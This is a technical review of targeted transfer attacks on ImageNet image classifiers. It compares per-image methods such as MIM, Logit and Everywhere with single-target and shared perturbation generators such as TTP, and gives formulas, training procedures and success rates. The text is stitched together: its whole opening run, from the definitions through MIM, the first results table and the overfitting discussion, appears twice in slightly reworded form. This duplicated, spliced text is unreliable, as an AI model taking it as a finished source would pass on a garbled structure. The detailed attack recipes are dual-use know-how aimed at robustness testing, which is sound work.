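# Targeted adversarial attacks on image classifiers: one generator for many target classes or one for each

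## What a targeted black-box attack has to achieve

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that gives an image a score for every class on a fixed list and outputs the class with the highest score. The classifiers discussed here mostly choose among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An adversarial attack changes an image slightly so that the classifier outputs a wrong class but a person would still see the same picture. Testers run such attacks to find out how robust a classifier is, and a weak attack makes the classifier look safer than it is. *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) raises this risk for targeted attacks in particular.

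An attacker adds a perturbation, a pattern of small changes to the pixel values, to a photo of a panda. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, such as "soccer ball" or "killer whale". A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the target class, a wrong class that the attacker picked beforehand. If the target class is "sea lion", an output of "killer whale" is a failure.

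How hard a targeted attack is depends on what the attacker knows about the classifier. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows its architecture and weights and can compute its gradients, which measure how much the score for "sea lion" would rise or fall if each pixel changed a little. In the black-box setting, the attacker has neither weights nor gradients. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) splits the black-box setting further by whether the attacker may probe the classifier, that is, send it images and look at the outputs. The attacks compared here don't use probing. The attacker prepares the perturbation on a surrogate model, a classifier he fully controls, and then applies it to the victim model, the one he wants to attack. A perturbation transfers if it also works on the victim model.

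Many papers, including *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), call the victim the "target model". This use of "target" is unrelated to the target class.

### The goal as a formula

Write $x$ for the panda photo, $\delta$ for the perturbation, $c$ for the target class and $F$ for the victim model, with $F(\cdot)_i$ as its score for class $i$. The attack succeeds if

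$$\arg\max_i F(x+\delta)_i = c \quad\text{while}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The left half requires "sea lion" to be the victim's highest-scoring class for the changed photo. The right half is the perturbation budget, which limits $\|\delta\|_\infty$, the largest change to any pixel value, to at most $\epsilon$.

The usual budget is 16/255. A digital photo stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue, and the attack may change each number by up to 16, about 6% of the full range. A red value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 104 to 136. The budget doesn't limit the total change, so all 268,203 numbers in a 299 by 299 colour image may change by the full 16 at once, which leaves a lot of room for a structured pattern.

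A budget $\epsilon$ of 16/255 in papers that scale pixel values to the range 0 to 1 is the same as a budget of 16 in papers that keep the original scale. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, describe this budget as common practice, but older results often used others. The 2017 competition that Kurakin and colleagues report drew the budget at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16, and some early targeted experiments allowed 48. Because budgets vary this much, a success rate means little unless $\epsilon$ is reported with it.

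### Why the target class rarely transfers

Against a white box the problem is nearly solved. A good example is MIM, the momentum iterative method, which Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, introduced. It starts from the clean image and takes a fixed number of small steps. For a target class $c$, each step computes

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, c)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, c)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

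Here $J$ is the surrogate's loss for class $c$, which falls as the surrogate's confidence in "sea lion" rises. The running sum $g$ carries over the gradients of earlier steps (with $\mu = 1$ it adds them all up), which keeps the direction steady. Each step then moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss. With ten steps and a budget of 16, $\alpha$ is 1.6.

Both experiments in the table use Inception-v3, an image network from Google, as the surrogate, with a budget of 16 and ten steps.

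| Network under attack | Untargeted success, Dong and colleagues (%) | Targeted success, Yang and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (the surrogate itself) | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Inception-v4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 48.0 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 35.6 | 0.4 |
| DenseNet-201 | not in the experiment | 0.2 |
| GoogLeNet | not in the experiment | 0.2 |
| VGG-16 | not in the experiment | 0.3 |

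MIM nearly always produces the target class on its own surrogate, but on other networks it does so in at most 1% of attempts. The two experiments used different sets of 1,000 images, so small differences between the columns are not meaningful, but this gap is large. The lowest figures are barely distinguishable from the 0.1% success rate of a classifier that picks one of the 1,000 classes at random.

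The 2017 competition, in which the organisers ran teams' attacks against classifiers that other teams had hardened, also shows the gap between untargeted and targeted attacks. Kurakin and colleagues give a top score of 0.78 for untargeted attacks and 0.40 for targeted ones, where 1 would mean success on every image against every defence. The 0.40 overstates what an attacker could do to an unknown network, because the winning team, which also developed MIM, had observed no targeted transfer and so aimed its entry at several commonly used public networks. Every targeted attack in the final round also failed on every image against at least one defence.

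Targeted attacks transfer between networks less well than untargeted ones, partly for geometric reasons. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) took a flat slice through the space of possible images around a photo and plotted which class each of five networks outputs at every point. The region where a network outputs the correct class has almost the same border in all five. An untargeted attack only has to cross that border, so a step that works on one network tends to work on the others. Farther from the photo, the networks put different labels on the same points, and each network's slice contained at most 21 of the 1,000 classes. A targeted attack has to land inside the region for one particular class, such as "sea lion", and that region may lie elsewhere in the victim network or be missing from that part of the space.

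Their transfer measurements are consistent with this. When the perturbations were prepared on a single network, the other networks classified 0 to 4% of 100 test images as the target class. The perturbations were also large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 on the 0–255 scale, while a perturbation within a budget of 16 can reach at most 16 on that measure.

The usual explanation for the failure is that the attack overfits to the surrogate's decision boundary, the border between images that the surrogate assigns to different classes. The boundaries of different networks are similar in outline but differ in detail. Dong and colleagues describe "exceptional decision regions", pockets near an image where one network outputs a class that other networks do not. Step-by-step optimisation easily ends in such a pocket, because its loss does not distinguish a quirk of the surrogate from something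 that all networks have learned about sea lions. Dong and colleagues compare the search for a perturbation to training a model, with the surrogates as the training data and transfer as performance on new data. On that view, an attack with one surrogate is like a model fitted to a single example, so it is unlikely to generalise.

Yang and colleagues checked this directly by stretching perturbations to the full pixel range and feeding them, as images on their own, to networks that had not been used to make them. For MIM's perturbations, the average confidence in the target class was below 0.01. For perturbations from a generator they had trained on Inception-v3, it was 0.46 on DenseNet-201, 0.44 on Inception-v4 and 0.35 on ResNet-152. Several networks therefore classify the generator's perturbations as the target even without a photo underneath. I would not call this proof that overfitting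 causes the failure, but it is what one would expect if it did.

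## What a targeted black-box attack has to achieve

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that gives an image a score for every class on a fixed list and outputs the class with the highest score. The classifiers discussed here mostly choose among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An adversarial attack changes an image slightly so that the classifier outputs a wrong class, although a person would still see the same picture. Testers run such attacks to find out how robust a classifier is, and a weak attack makes the classifier look safer than it is. *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) raises this risk for targeted attacks in particular.

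An attacker adds a perturbation, a pattern of small changes to the pixel values, to a photo of a panda. In an untargeted attack, any wrong output counts as a success, whether it is "soccer ball" or "killer whale". In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one wrong class beforehand, the target class, and succeeds only if the classifier outputs that class. If the target class is "sea lion", an output of "killer whale" is a failure.

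The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on what the attacker knows about the classifier. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows its architecture and weights, and so can compute its gradients, which measure how much the score for "sea lion" would rise or fall if each pixel changed a little. In the black-box setting, the attacker has neither weights nor gradients. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) divides the black-box setting by whether the attacker can probe the classifier, that is, send it images and look at the outputs. The attacks compared here don't use probing. Instead, the attacker prepares the perturbation on a surrogate model, a classifier under the attacker's full control, and then applies it to the victim model, the black-box classifier the attacker wants to fool. A perturbation that also works on the victim model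 is said to transfer.

Many papers, including *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), call the victim model the "target model". This term is easy to confuse with "target class", but the two are unrelated.

### The goal as a formula

Write $x$ for the panda photo, $\delta$ for the perturbation, $c$ for the target class and $F$ for the victim model, with $F(\cdot)_i$ as its score for class $i$. The attack succeeds if

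$$\arg\max_i F(x+\delta)_i = c \quad\text{while}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The left half requires "sea lion" to be the victim's highest-scoring class for the changed photo. The right half is the perturbation budget. It limits the change in each pixel value to at most $\epsilon$, because $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change anywhere in the image.

The usual budget is 16/255. A digital photo stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. Under this budget, a red value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136, a shift of up to about 6% of the full range. The budget limits each number separately, with no cap on the total change, so all 268,203 numbers in a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels may move by the full 16 at once, which leaves a lot of room for a structured pattern.

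Papers that scale pixel values to the range 0 to 1 write the budget as 16/255, and papers that keep the original scale write the same budget as 16. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes this budget as common practice, but older results often used others, so a success rate is close to meaningless without its $\epsilon$. The 2017 competition that Kurakin and colleagues report drew the budget at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16, and some early targeted experiments allowed 48.

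### Why the target class rarely transfers

Against a white box the problem is nearly solved. A good example is MIM, the momentum iterative method, which Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, introduced. It starts from the clean image and takes a fixed number of small steps. For a target class $c$, each step computes

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, c)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, c)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

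Here $J$ is the surrogate's loss for class $c$, which falls as the surrogate's confidence in "sea lion" rises. The running sum $g$ includes the gradients of earlier steps (with $\mu = 1$ it adds them all), which keeps the direction steady. Every pixel value then moves by $\alpha$ in whichever direction lowers the loss. With ten steps and a budget of 16, $\alpha$ is 1.6.

Both experiments in the table use Inception-v3, an image network from Google, as the surrogate, with a budget of 16 and ten steps.

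| Network under attack | Untargeted success, Dong and colleagues (%) | Targeted success, Yang and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (the surrogate itself) | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Inception-v4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 48.0 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 35.6 | 0.4 |
| DenseNet-201 | – | 0.2 |
| GoogLeNet | – | 0.2 |
| VGG-16 | – | 0.3 |

MIM nearly always produces the target class on its own surrogate, but does so in at most 1% of attempts on other networks. The two experiments used different sets of 1,000 images, so small differences between the columns are not meaningful, but this gap is large. A classifier that picked one of the 1,000 classes at random would hit the target 0.1% of the time, so the lowest figures are barely distinguishable from chance.

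The 2017 competition, whose organisers ran each team's attacks against classifiers that other teams had hardened, provides similar evidence. Kurakin and colleagues report top scores of 0.78 for untargeted attacks and 0.40 for targeted ones, where 1 would mean success on every image against every defence. Even 0.40 overstates what an attacker could do to an unknown network, because the winning team, which also developed MIM, had observed no targeted transfer and so aimed its entry at several commonly used public networks. Every targeted attack also failed on every image against at least one defence.

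Part of the reason is geometric. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) takes a flat slice through the space of possible images around a photo and plots which class each of five networks outputs at every point. The region where the output is correct has almost the same border for all five networks. An untargeted attack only has to cross that border, and a step that crosses it for one network tends to cross it for the others. Farther from the photo, the networks label the same points differently, and each network's slice contains at most 21 of the 1,000 classes. A targeted attack has to land inside the region for one particular class, such as "sea lion", and in the victim network that region may lie elsewhere or be missing from that part of the space.

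In their transfer measurements, perturbations prepared on a single network made the other networks output the target class for 0 to 4% of 100 test images, even though the perturbations were large. Their root-mean-square change was about 23 on the 0–255 scale, while a budget that limits the change in each pixel value to 16 would keep it at or below 16.

This failure is usually called overfitting to the surrogate's decision boundary, the border between images it assigns to one class and images it assigns to another. The boundaries of different networks are similar overall but differ in detail. Dong and colleagues describe "exceptional decision regions", pockets near an image where one network outputs a class that other networks do not. Step-by-step optimisation easily ends in such a pocket, because its loss doesn't distinguish a quirk of the surrogate from a feature of sea lions that all the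 networks have learned. Dong and colleagues compare searching for a perturbation to training a model, with the surrogates as the training data and transfer as performance on new data. On that view, an attack with one surrogate is like a model fitted to a single example, so we should not expect it to generalise.

Yang and colleagues also checked this directly by stretching perturbations to the full pixel range and feeding them, as images on their own, to networks that had not been used to make them. For MIM's perturbations, the average confidence in the target class was below 0.01. For perturbations from a network trained to generate them, also with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it was 0.46 on DenseNet-201, 0.44 on Inception-v4 and 0.35 on ResNet-152. The generated patterns evidently contain something that several classifiers associate with the target class even without a photo underneath.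 This is what one would expect if overfitting causes MIM's failure, though it doesn't prove that it does.

MIM's figures also partly reflect its short run of ten steps. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) cites a 2021 finding by Zhao, Liu and Larson that targeted attacks need far more steps than untargeted ones to converge. In *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), a later per-image method's targeted success rate rose from 31.4% after 20 steps to 71.8% after 300 for one pairing of surrogate and victim, but only from 3.4% to 11.6% for another. MIM at ten steps is therefore a historical baseline. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the strongest per-image attack, prepared on ResNet-50, reached the target on 79 to 89% of images for three other convolutional networks.

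### Three designs and what they minimise

A per-image attack, such as MIM, runs a new optimisation for every image and every target. The alternative is to train a generator, a network that turns any image into a perturbation in one run. A single-target generator handles one fixed target class, so an attacker who wants eight target classes must train eight generators. A multi-target generator, also called a shared generator, takes the target class as a second input, so the same network can receive the panda photo with "sea lion" or with "viaduct". Conditioning is how the attacker encodes the target class and feeds it to the network.

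The training objective for a shared generator is the same in Yang and colleagues and in Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks*. With $f$ for the surrogate and $G_w$ for a generator with weights $w$, it reads

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X},\; c\sim\mathcal{C}}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+G_w(x,c)),\, c\big)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|G_w(x,c)\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

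CE is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gives to the target class. The loss is about 4.6 when that probability is 0.01 and about 0.1 when it is 0.9. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over images $x$ drawn at random from a training set $\mathcal{X}$ and target classes $c$ drawn at random from a list $\mathcal{C}$.

In each training step, the attacker draws a batch of images (32 in the experiments of Yang and colleagues) and, independently, a target class for each. The generator produces a perturbation for each pair, the surrogate scores the perturbed images, and the attacker computes the loss. The attacker then backpropagates the loss through the surrogate into the generator, but updates only the generator's weights. The images need no labels, since the loss doesn't depend on their true classes. To keep the perturbation within the budget, Yang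 and colleagues pass the generator's raw output through tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and multiply the result by $\epsilon$.

For a single-target generator the class $c$ is fixed, and the average runs over images alone:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X}}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+G_w(x)),\, c\big)\Big],$$

with the same budget. Every weight in the network can then serve "sea lion", whereas a shared generator has to fit all its classes into one set of weights. (Some single-target methods replace cross-entropy with another loss, but the fixed class is common to all of them.) If one fixes the image as well and optimises $\delta$ directly, what remains is the per-image problem.

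A generator's advantage is supposed to come from the averaging. It has to find patterns that work on thousands of different images, whereas a perturbation tuned to one panda photo can exploit accidents of that photo. But the generator still depends on the surrogate. The victim $F$ appears in neither objective, so a generator with a very low training loss can still fail to transfer. Transfer therefore has to be tested on other networks.

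### The usual test

Most of the generator results come from one protocol, which tests attacks on the ImageNet-NeurIPS set of 1,000 photos from the 2017 competition. Kurakin and colleagues collected pictures that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and then checked the labels by hand. The attacker trains the generator on other images, usually the ImageNet training set, with a single surrogate, typically Inception-v3 or ResNet-152.

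Yang and colleagues aimed each of the 1,000 images at eight target classes, for a total of 8,000 attacks per victim, and Fang and colleagues used the same eight classes. The attack success rate is the percentage of perturbed images that the victim assigns to the intended class, averaged over the eight classes. MIM's 0.2% on GoogLeNet is therefore about 16 successes in 8,000 attempts. Eight is a small fraction of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the results may not hold for larger sets of targets.

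The same name can refer to different measures in different papers. Gu and colleagues define "fooling rate" as a percentage of only those images on which the attack already worked against the surrogate, which can be higher than a percentage of all images. In untargeted work, "fooling rate" usually counts any misclassification.

A fair average includes only victims that were not used in training. Papers often print the surrogate's own result in the same row, marked with an asterisk, and it must be left out of the average. For MIM with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the mean over the six other networks in the table above is 0.5%; including the surrogate would raise it to 14.7%. The averages in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues include the surrogate, so they are not comparable with averages over unseen victims alone.

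## Attacking without a shared model: per-image optimisation and one generator per class

A tester who wants a victim model to output "sea lion" can optimise a separate perturbation for each image, or train one generator for "sea lion" and another for each further target class. A generator shared across target classes is worth training only if it beats both methods on success rate or compute. Per-image attacks have improved so much since 2020 that older comparisons overstate the advantage of generators.

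### Per-image attacks after MIM

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, traced much of the weakness of per-image attacks to two habits: stopping after 20 steps or fewer, and using the cross-entropy loss. Their Logit attack takes 300 steps and minimises

$$L_{\text{Logit}} = -z_c(x+\delta),$$

where $z_c$ is the surrogate's logit for the target class, the raw score that the network computes before the softmax function turns all 1,000 scores into probabilities.

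Cross-entropy works badly over so many steps. Its derivative with respect to $z_c$ is $p_c - 1$, where $p_c$ is the probability that the surrogate assigns to "sea lion". The derivative shrinks in magnitude from −0.5 when $p_c$ is 0.5 to −0.01 when $p_c$ is 0.99, so the attack stalls as $p_c$ approaches 1. The derivative of the Logit loss is always −1, so the sea lion score keeps rising.

This is the explanation that Zhao and colleagues give, but it can't be complete. Their attack includes MIM's momentum, which divides each gradient by its size, and then uses only the signs, so a gradient that merely shrinks would produce the same step. The direction of the gradient also differs, however. Written out in full, the cross-entropy gradient is

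$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = -(1-p_c)\Big(\nabla_x z_c - \sum_{j\neq c}\frac{p_j}{1-p_c}\,\nabla_x z_j\Big).$$

The factor $1-p_c$ cancels when the attack divides by the gradient's size. The rest of the gradient raises the sea lion score relative to its closest rivals on the surrogate, whereas Logit raises the sea lion score alone. The closest rivals depend partly on the surrogate, which may be why ignoring them helps transfer.

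The attack also feeds the surrogate a randomly resized and padded copy of the image at each step. This technique, called diverse inputs, was essential. It raised targeted transfer substantially on its own, while adding only momentum left transfer about as poor as before. With diverse inputs and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the cross-entropy attack made DenseNet-121 predict the target class for 26.9% of images after 20 steps and 42.6% after 300. With the logit loss, the rate rose from 29.3% to 72.5% between 20 and 300 steps, so an experiment that stopped at 20 steps would have found almost no difference between the two losses.

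The choice of surrogate matters as much as the loss. From Inception-v3, the same 300-step Logit attack reached only 5.3% on DenseNet-121, 3.7% on VGG-16 and 2.9% on ResNet-50. Zhao and colleagues suggest that skip connections, the shortcuts between layers in ResNet and DenseNet, make perturbations transfer better. Yang and colleagues also found Logit weak from Inception-v3, averaging 3.2% over six victims, which agrees with the original paper. Their 8.9% from ResNet-152 is harder to reconcile with it, because ResNet-152 has skip connections.

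Success also depends on the target class. Logit succeeded on 83.8% of images when the target was the class that the classifier ranked second for the clean photo, but on only 52.8% when it was the lowest-ranked class. Cross-entropy's success rate fell from 89.9% to 25.1%. Someone who tests only targets that the classifier already ranks highly will therefore miss most of Logit's advantage. Zhao and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, with perturbations prepared on four networks at once. The service's list of labels included the target for 18 of 100 images.

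Self-universality, or SU, adds a second view of the image. At each step the attack takes the whole perturbed image and a random crop of it, and computes the target loss on both. It also rewards similarity between the surrogate's internal features for the two:

$$L_{\text{SU}} = J(x',c) + J(\mathrm{crop}(x'),c) - \lambda\cos\big(h(x'),\,h(\mathrm{crop}(x'))\big),$$

where $x'$ is the perturbed image, $h$ the features at a middle layer and $\lambda$ a weight. The idea is that a perturbation which means "sea lion" in any part of the image depends less on the panda underneath. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) reports a run time of 2.3 seconds, because a step needs only two forward passes through the surrogate. Combined with the Logit loss, SU gained little. The paper's explanation is that the logit can grow without limit while a cosine can't exceed 1,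 so the logit term soon dominates the sum.

*Everywhere Attack* carries the same idea further. It splits the image into small regions and tries to plant the target class in all of them, so the panda photo ends up with many faint sea lions instead of one. Networks differ in which part of a photo most influences their output, so a single sea lion placed where it sways the surrogate may have little effect on the victim. With copies everywhere, some are likely to fall in regions that influence the victim's output. *Everywhere Attack* gives a second reason, based on earlier work: perturbations that depend on interactions between distant parts of an image tend to transfer poorly, and small self-contained copies avoid such interactions.

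The strongest version combines this with clean feature mixup (CFM), which randomly blends the surrogate's internal features for the perturbed image with those of unrelated clean photos. The perturbation has to produce "sea lion" despite this interference, so it is harder for the attack to rely on a fragile quirk of the surrogate.

Liu, Peng and colleagues tested all three attacks in *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2026), using eight target classes and the usual perturbation limit of 16/255. The table gives averages over the six convolutional victim models other than the surrogate.

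| Per-image attack | From Inception-v3 (%) | From ResNet-152 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 3.2 | 9.9 |
| SU, combined with Logit | 4.3 | 12.8 |
| Everywhere, combined with CFM | 42.4 | 54.7 |

The shared generator of Yang and colleagues averages 51.1% on the same victims with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 47.0% with ResNet-152. In 2021 it was far ahead of every per-image attack in their comparison, but a newer per-image attack has now overtaken it with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The newer attack is still weak against some victims with a different architecture, such as ViT-B, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, where it reaches 11.8%.

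It's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from planting copies and how much from CFM. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, CFM alone averaged 54.7% across VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, and Everywhere averaged 60.5%. L2T, an attack designed for untargeted use, averaged 82.8% on the same three networks. The benchmark's commentary nevertheless calls Everywhere the state of the art. L2T is also worth trying as a strong per-image baseline.

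Success rates for Logit may not be comparable between papers, even when they name the same surrogate. From ResNet-50 to VGG-16, that benchmark reports 22.8%, while Zhao and colleagues reported 62.7%. In the benchmark, Logit reached the target on only 57.2% of images even on the surrogate itself, which suggests that the two experiments used different versions of ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues recommend the newer public weights, whose training made the network more robust and therefore harder to attack.

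### When the tester may query the victim

If the tester can query the victim, an attack can use the victim's outputs instead of a surrogate. Score-based attacks need the victim's scores for the classes, and decision-based attacks need only its top label. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a decision-based attack that also needs at least one photo the victim already classifies as the target. The attack compares a sea lion photo with the panda photo, notes whether each pixel value is higher or lower in the sea lion photo, and shifts all of the panda's values by the same amount in those directions. If one query returns "sea lion", the attack then flips blocks of these directions and keeps the flips that allow a smaller shift. Against DenseNet-121 on ImageNet, it succeeded on 24.6% of images within 1,000 queries and 40.2% within 5,000. With 30 photos of the target class instead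 of one, the success rate within 5,000 queries rose to 77.4%. These tests used a budget of 51/255, more than three times the usual 16/255, so the rates are weak evidence of how GuidedRay would compare with a transfer attack at the usual budget. An operator can also easily notice or block thousands of similar queries per image.

### One generator for each target class

With a single-target generator, the optimisation happens during training. The main methods differ in the loss used to train the generator and in whether the attacker needs photos of the target class.

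GAP (2018) was the first of them, and trains the generator with ordinary cross-entropy on the surrogate's output, as in the single-target objective given earlier. CD-AP (2019), also written CDA, uses a relativistic cross-entropy, which applies the loss to the difference between the surrogate's scores for the perturbed photo and for the clean one. This rewards the change that the perturbation causes, regardless of the clean photo's scores. Neither method needs a picture of a sea lion, because both get all their information about that class from the surrogate's output.

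Naseer, Khan and colleagues argued in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) that this dependence on the surrogate's class boundaries limits transfer. Their method, TTP, trains the generator to make perturbed photos produce the same outputs in the surrogate as real photos of the target class. For "sea lion", the attacker collects 1,300 sea lion photos and 50,000 photos of other things. The paper calls the surrogate a discriminator, although its weights are frozen during the attack. One training step runs as follows.

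1. Draw $N$ ordinary photos and $N$ sea lion photos. Make an altered copy of each ordinary photo by rotating, cropping, flipping or recolouring it.
2. Run the ordinary photos and their altered copies through the generator. Smooth the outputs with a small blur, then clip them so that no pixel value differs from its input by more than $\epsilon$.
3. Feed the perturbed photos, the perturbed copies and the untouched sea lion photos to the surrogate, and convert each output to probabilities with softmax.
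4. Compute three losses, described below, and add them with equal weight.
5. Backpropagate the sum through the surrogate and update the generator.

The first loss compares the probabilities for perturbed photos with those for sea lion photos. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability of class $j$ for the $i$-th perturbed photo, and $q_{ij}$ the same for the $i$-th sea lion photo. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is

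$$D(P'\|Q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

It changes if $P'$ and $Q$ swap places, so TTP adds both directions:

$$\mathcal{L} = D(P'\|Q) + D(Q\|P').$$

Unlike cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the target class's probability rises, this loss increases again if that probability goes too high. Suppose the surrogate gives a real sea lion photo 0.9 for "sea lion" and 0.1 for "dugong", a similar sea mammal. A perturbed panda with 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of about 0.54. The loss is zero at 0.9 and 0.1, and rises to about 0.22 at 0.99 and 0.01. The generator therefore has to reproduce a sea lion's weaker resemblances to other classes, such as the dugong, as well as its label. Several networks are more likely to share these resemblances than an extreme score found on one network.

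The second loss, $\mathcal{L}^{aug}$, is the same formula applied to the altered copies. It favours patterns that still work after a rotation or a change of colour.

The third loss, $\mathcal{L}^{sim}$, concerns the relations among photos in a batch. For every pair of sea lion photos, TTP computes the cosine similarity of the surrogate's outputs, which gives an $N$ by $N$ table. It fills a second table with the similarities between the perturbed photos and the perturbed copies. A softmax turns each row into probabilities, and the loss is again the divergence between the two tables in both directions. This spreads the perturbed photos out as the real sea lion photos are, so they don't all collapse onto one typical output.

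In an ablation that added the parts of TTP one by one, Naseer and colleagues found that the first loss alone more than doubled the transfer of GAP and CD-AP to a VGG-16 trained on stylised images. Adding the altered copies brought another large gain, and the third loss brought a smaller one. Even with MoCo as the surrogate, a network that learned its features from unlabelled photos, TTP beat GAP and CD-AP trained with surrogates that had learned from labelled images.

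*Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced TTAA, which keeps TTP's first loss and adds a second test. A small network learns to tell the surrogate's middle-layer features for real target photos from those for perturbed photos, while the generator learns to fool it. During training, TTAA also deletes random squares from each perturbation so that the generator can't concentrate the whole sea lion pattern in one spot. Masked fine-tuning of a shared generator uses a similar technique. DGTA-PI, another single-target method from 2023, guides its generator with a learned prototype of the target class's pattern and adapts some of the generator's filters to each input photo.

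The next table compares four of these methods, all with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16. Each success rate is an average over networks other than the surrogate.

| Method | Photos of the target class | Success in the TTP experiments (%) | Success in the TTAA experiments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | none | 64.2 | 49.0 |
| CD-AP | none | 69.4 | 53.6 |
| TTP | 1,300 | 79.7 | 67.8 |
| TTAA | 1,300 | – | 82.1 |

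The TTP experiments used ten target classes and four victim models. The TTAA experiments used six victim models but only three target classes (great grey owl, goose and French bulldog), so the evidence for TTAA's lead is limited. The older methods rank in the same order in both sets of experiments.

TTP's advantage over CD-AP depends on the surrogate. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, TTP averaged 37.9% and CD-AP 11.6%. With Inception-v3, Yang and colleagues measured 46.0% for TTP and 45.1% for CD-AP on the eight-class protocol. An attacker using Inception-v3 would therefore gain little by collecting 1,300 photos for every class.

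The weak Logit figures overstate the lead of single-target generators over good per-image attacks. Zhao and colleagues compared Logit directly with TTP. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TTP reached 79.6% on DenseNet-121 and Logit 75.9%, and on VGG-16 the rates were 78.6% and 72.5%. With four ResNets as joint surrogates, Logit was ahead, by 99.4% to 92.9% on DenseNet-121 and 97.7% to 89.6% on VGG-16. The TTAA experiments included ODI, a 2022 per-image attack that renders the photo on randomly chosen 3D objects at each step. ODI averaged 66.6% from ResNet-50, against 67.8% for TTP, and 59.8% from VGG-19, against 36.9%.

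These results conflict with the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where ODI averaged 24.7% over three convolutional victims and TTP 52.3%. The benchmark's best single-target generator was M3D, which trains against two surrogate-like networks and penalises perturbations on which they disagree. It averaged 76.0%, below L2T's 82.8%. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing different categories of attack, and the reversals above support that warning. Together, the results suggest that neither kind of attack is always better, and that the choice of surrogate can decide which ranks higher.

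### Why a generator's perturbations transfer

The best-supported explanation is that the generator learns to draw a pattern of the target class, which works on any photo.

Yang and colleagues' results support this. When they showed other classifiers the perturbations alone, confidence in the target class was substantial for the generator's perturbations and near zero for MIM's. Their generator was shared across target classes, but a single-target generator should behave similarly because it must also work across varied photos. The test did not include one.

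The pattern depends surprisingly little on the training images. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Yang and colleagues' generators reached 79.9% success on DenseNet-201 when trained on ImageNet, 70.3% when trained on everyday scenes from MS-COCO and 60.4% when trained on 50,000 comic-book images. Even from comics, the generator could learn patterns that work on a network trained on photographs. When the training images were random noise, however, the attack worked poorly even on the surrogate. TTP also worked without training photographs. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it reached 76.3% on ResNet-152 when trained on paintings, against 80.6% when trained on photographs.

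A per-image attack can also find class patterns if it runs for long enough. Zhao and colleagues used the Logit loss to optimise one perturbation per class, starting from a plain grey image, and then added it unchanged to 1,000 photos. On VGG-16, these perturbations produced the target class for 65.9% of photos, averaged over all 1,000 classes, compared with 20.1% for cross-entropy. The rate on Inception-v3 was only 4.7%. When they removed the limit on perturbation size, Logit's perturbations also showed recognisable features of the target class, though less clearly than TTP's. MIM's near-zero confidence after ten steps therefore can't be generalised to every per-image method.

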